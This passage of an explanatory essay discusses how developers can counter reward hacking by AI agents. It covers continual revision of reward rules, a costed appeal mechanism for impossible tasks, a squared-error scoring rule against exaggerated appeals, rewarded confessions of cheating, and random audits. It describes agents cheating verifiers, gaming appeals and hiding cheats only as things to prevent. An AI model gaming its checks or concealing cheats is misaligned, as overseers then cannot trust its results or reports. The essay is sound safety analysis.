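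### Revising the rules as an institution would

Human organisations deal with a version of this problem without ever solving it. When tax authorities close a loophole, advisers look for the next one, so tax systems also need inspectors, random audits, courts and regular amendments to the rules. On this view, developers should also keep revising a composite reward and have procedures for finding its flaws.

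One such procedure is an appeal, which lets an agent earn some reward by reporting that its task is impossible. Without an appeal, the agent can earn reward on such a task only by cheating, and its alternative is to give up and earn nothing. Suppose a cheat always passes the verifier and the detector catches 90% of cheats. Cheating then earns 1 − 0.9w on average, where w is the penalty, so w must exceed 1.11 to make cheating worse than giving up. If the agent could instead report that a necessary file is missing, and earn 0.5 when a reviewer confirms this, a penalty above 0.56 would be enough. A smaller penalty also does less harm to honest work that the detector flags by mistake.

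Agents might learn to appeal whenever a task is hard. To discourage this, a developer can require evidence that is easy to check and have the agent state the probability q that the reviewer will uphold the appeal. The agent then loses

(q − y)²

where y is 1 if the reviewer upholds it and 0 otherwise. If the true chance is 30%, an agent that says 30% loses 0.21 on average, while one that says 90% loses 0.57, so exaggeration doesn't pay. But an agent that never appeals loses nothing under this rule. The developer therefore has to include some tasks that are known to be impossible and penalise silence on those.

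Developers can also ask the agent to report any cheating after it finishes, and reward the report for honesty separately from the work. OpenAI has tested such "confessions". If confessing doesn't lower the agent's reward for the task, the agent has less reason to hide what it did. Developers can then use each confirmed confession to add a test for that cheat to the verifier.

Liu and colleagues' simulations give some support for continual revision, since adding a rule after each loophole made exploitation harder. Random audits have stronger support from Moya and colleagues' proof about the limits of the training record.

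The comparison with institutions also has limits. Employees usually have reasons to do the job properly that don't depend on the latest rule, whereas reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever the current rules reward, over many thousands of attempts. Developers have to revise the rules as fast as training finds ways to exploit them. The reviewer that hears appeals and checks confessions is also a verifier, and if it is a language model, it may share the blind spots of the model it supervises. Some final decisions therefore have to rest on people or on tests that a persuasive answer can't influence. Both become harder to provide as agents take on longer work that fewer people can check.
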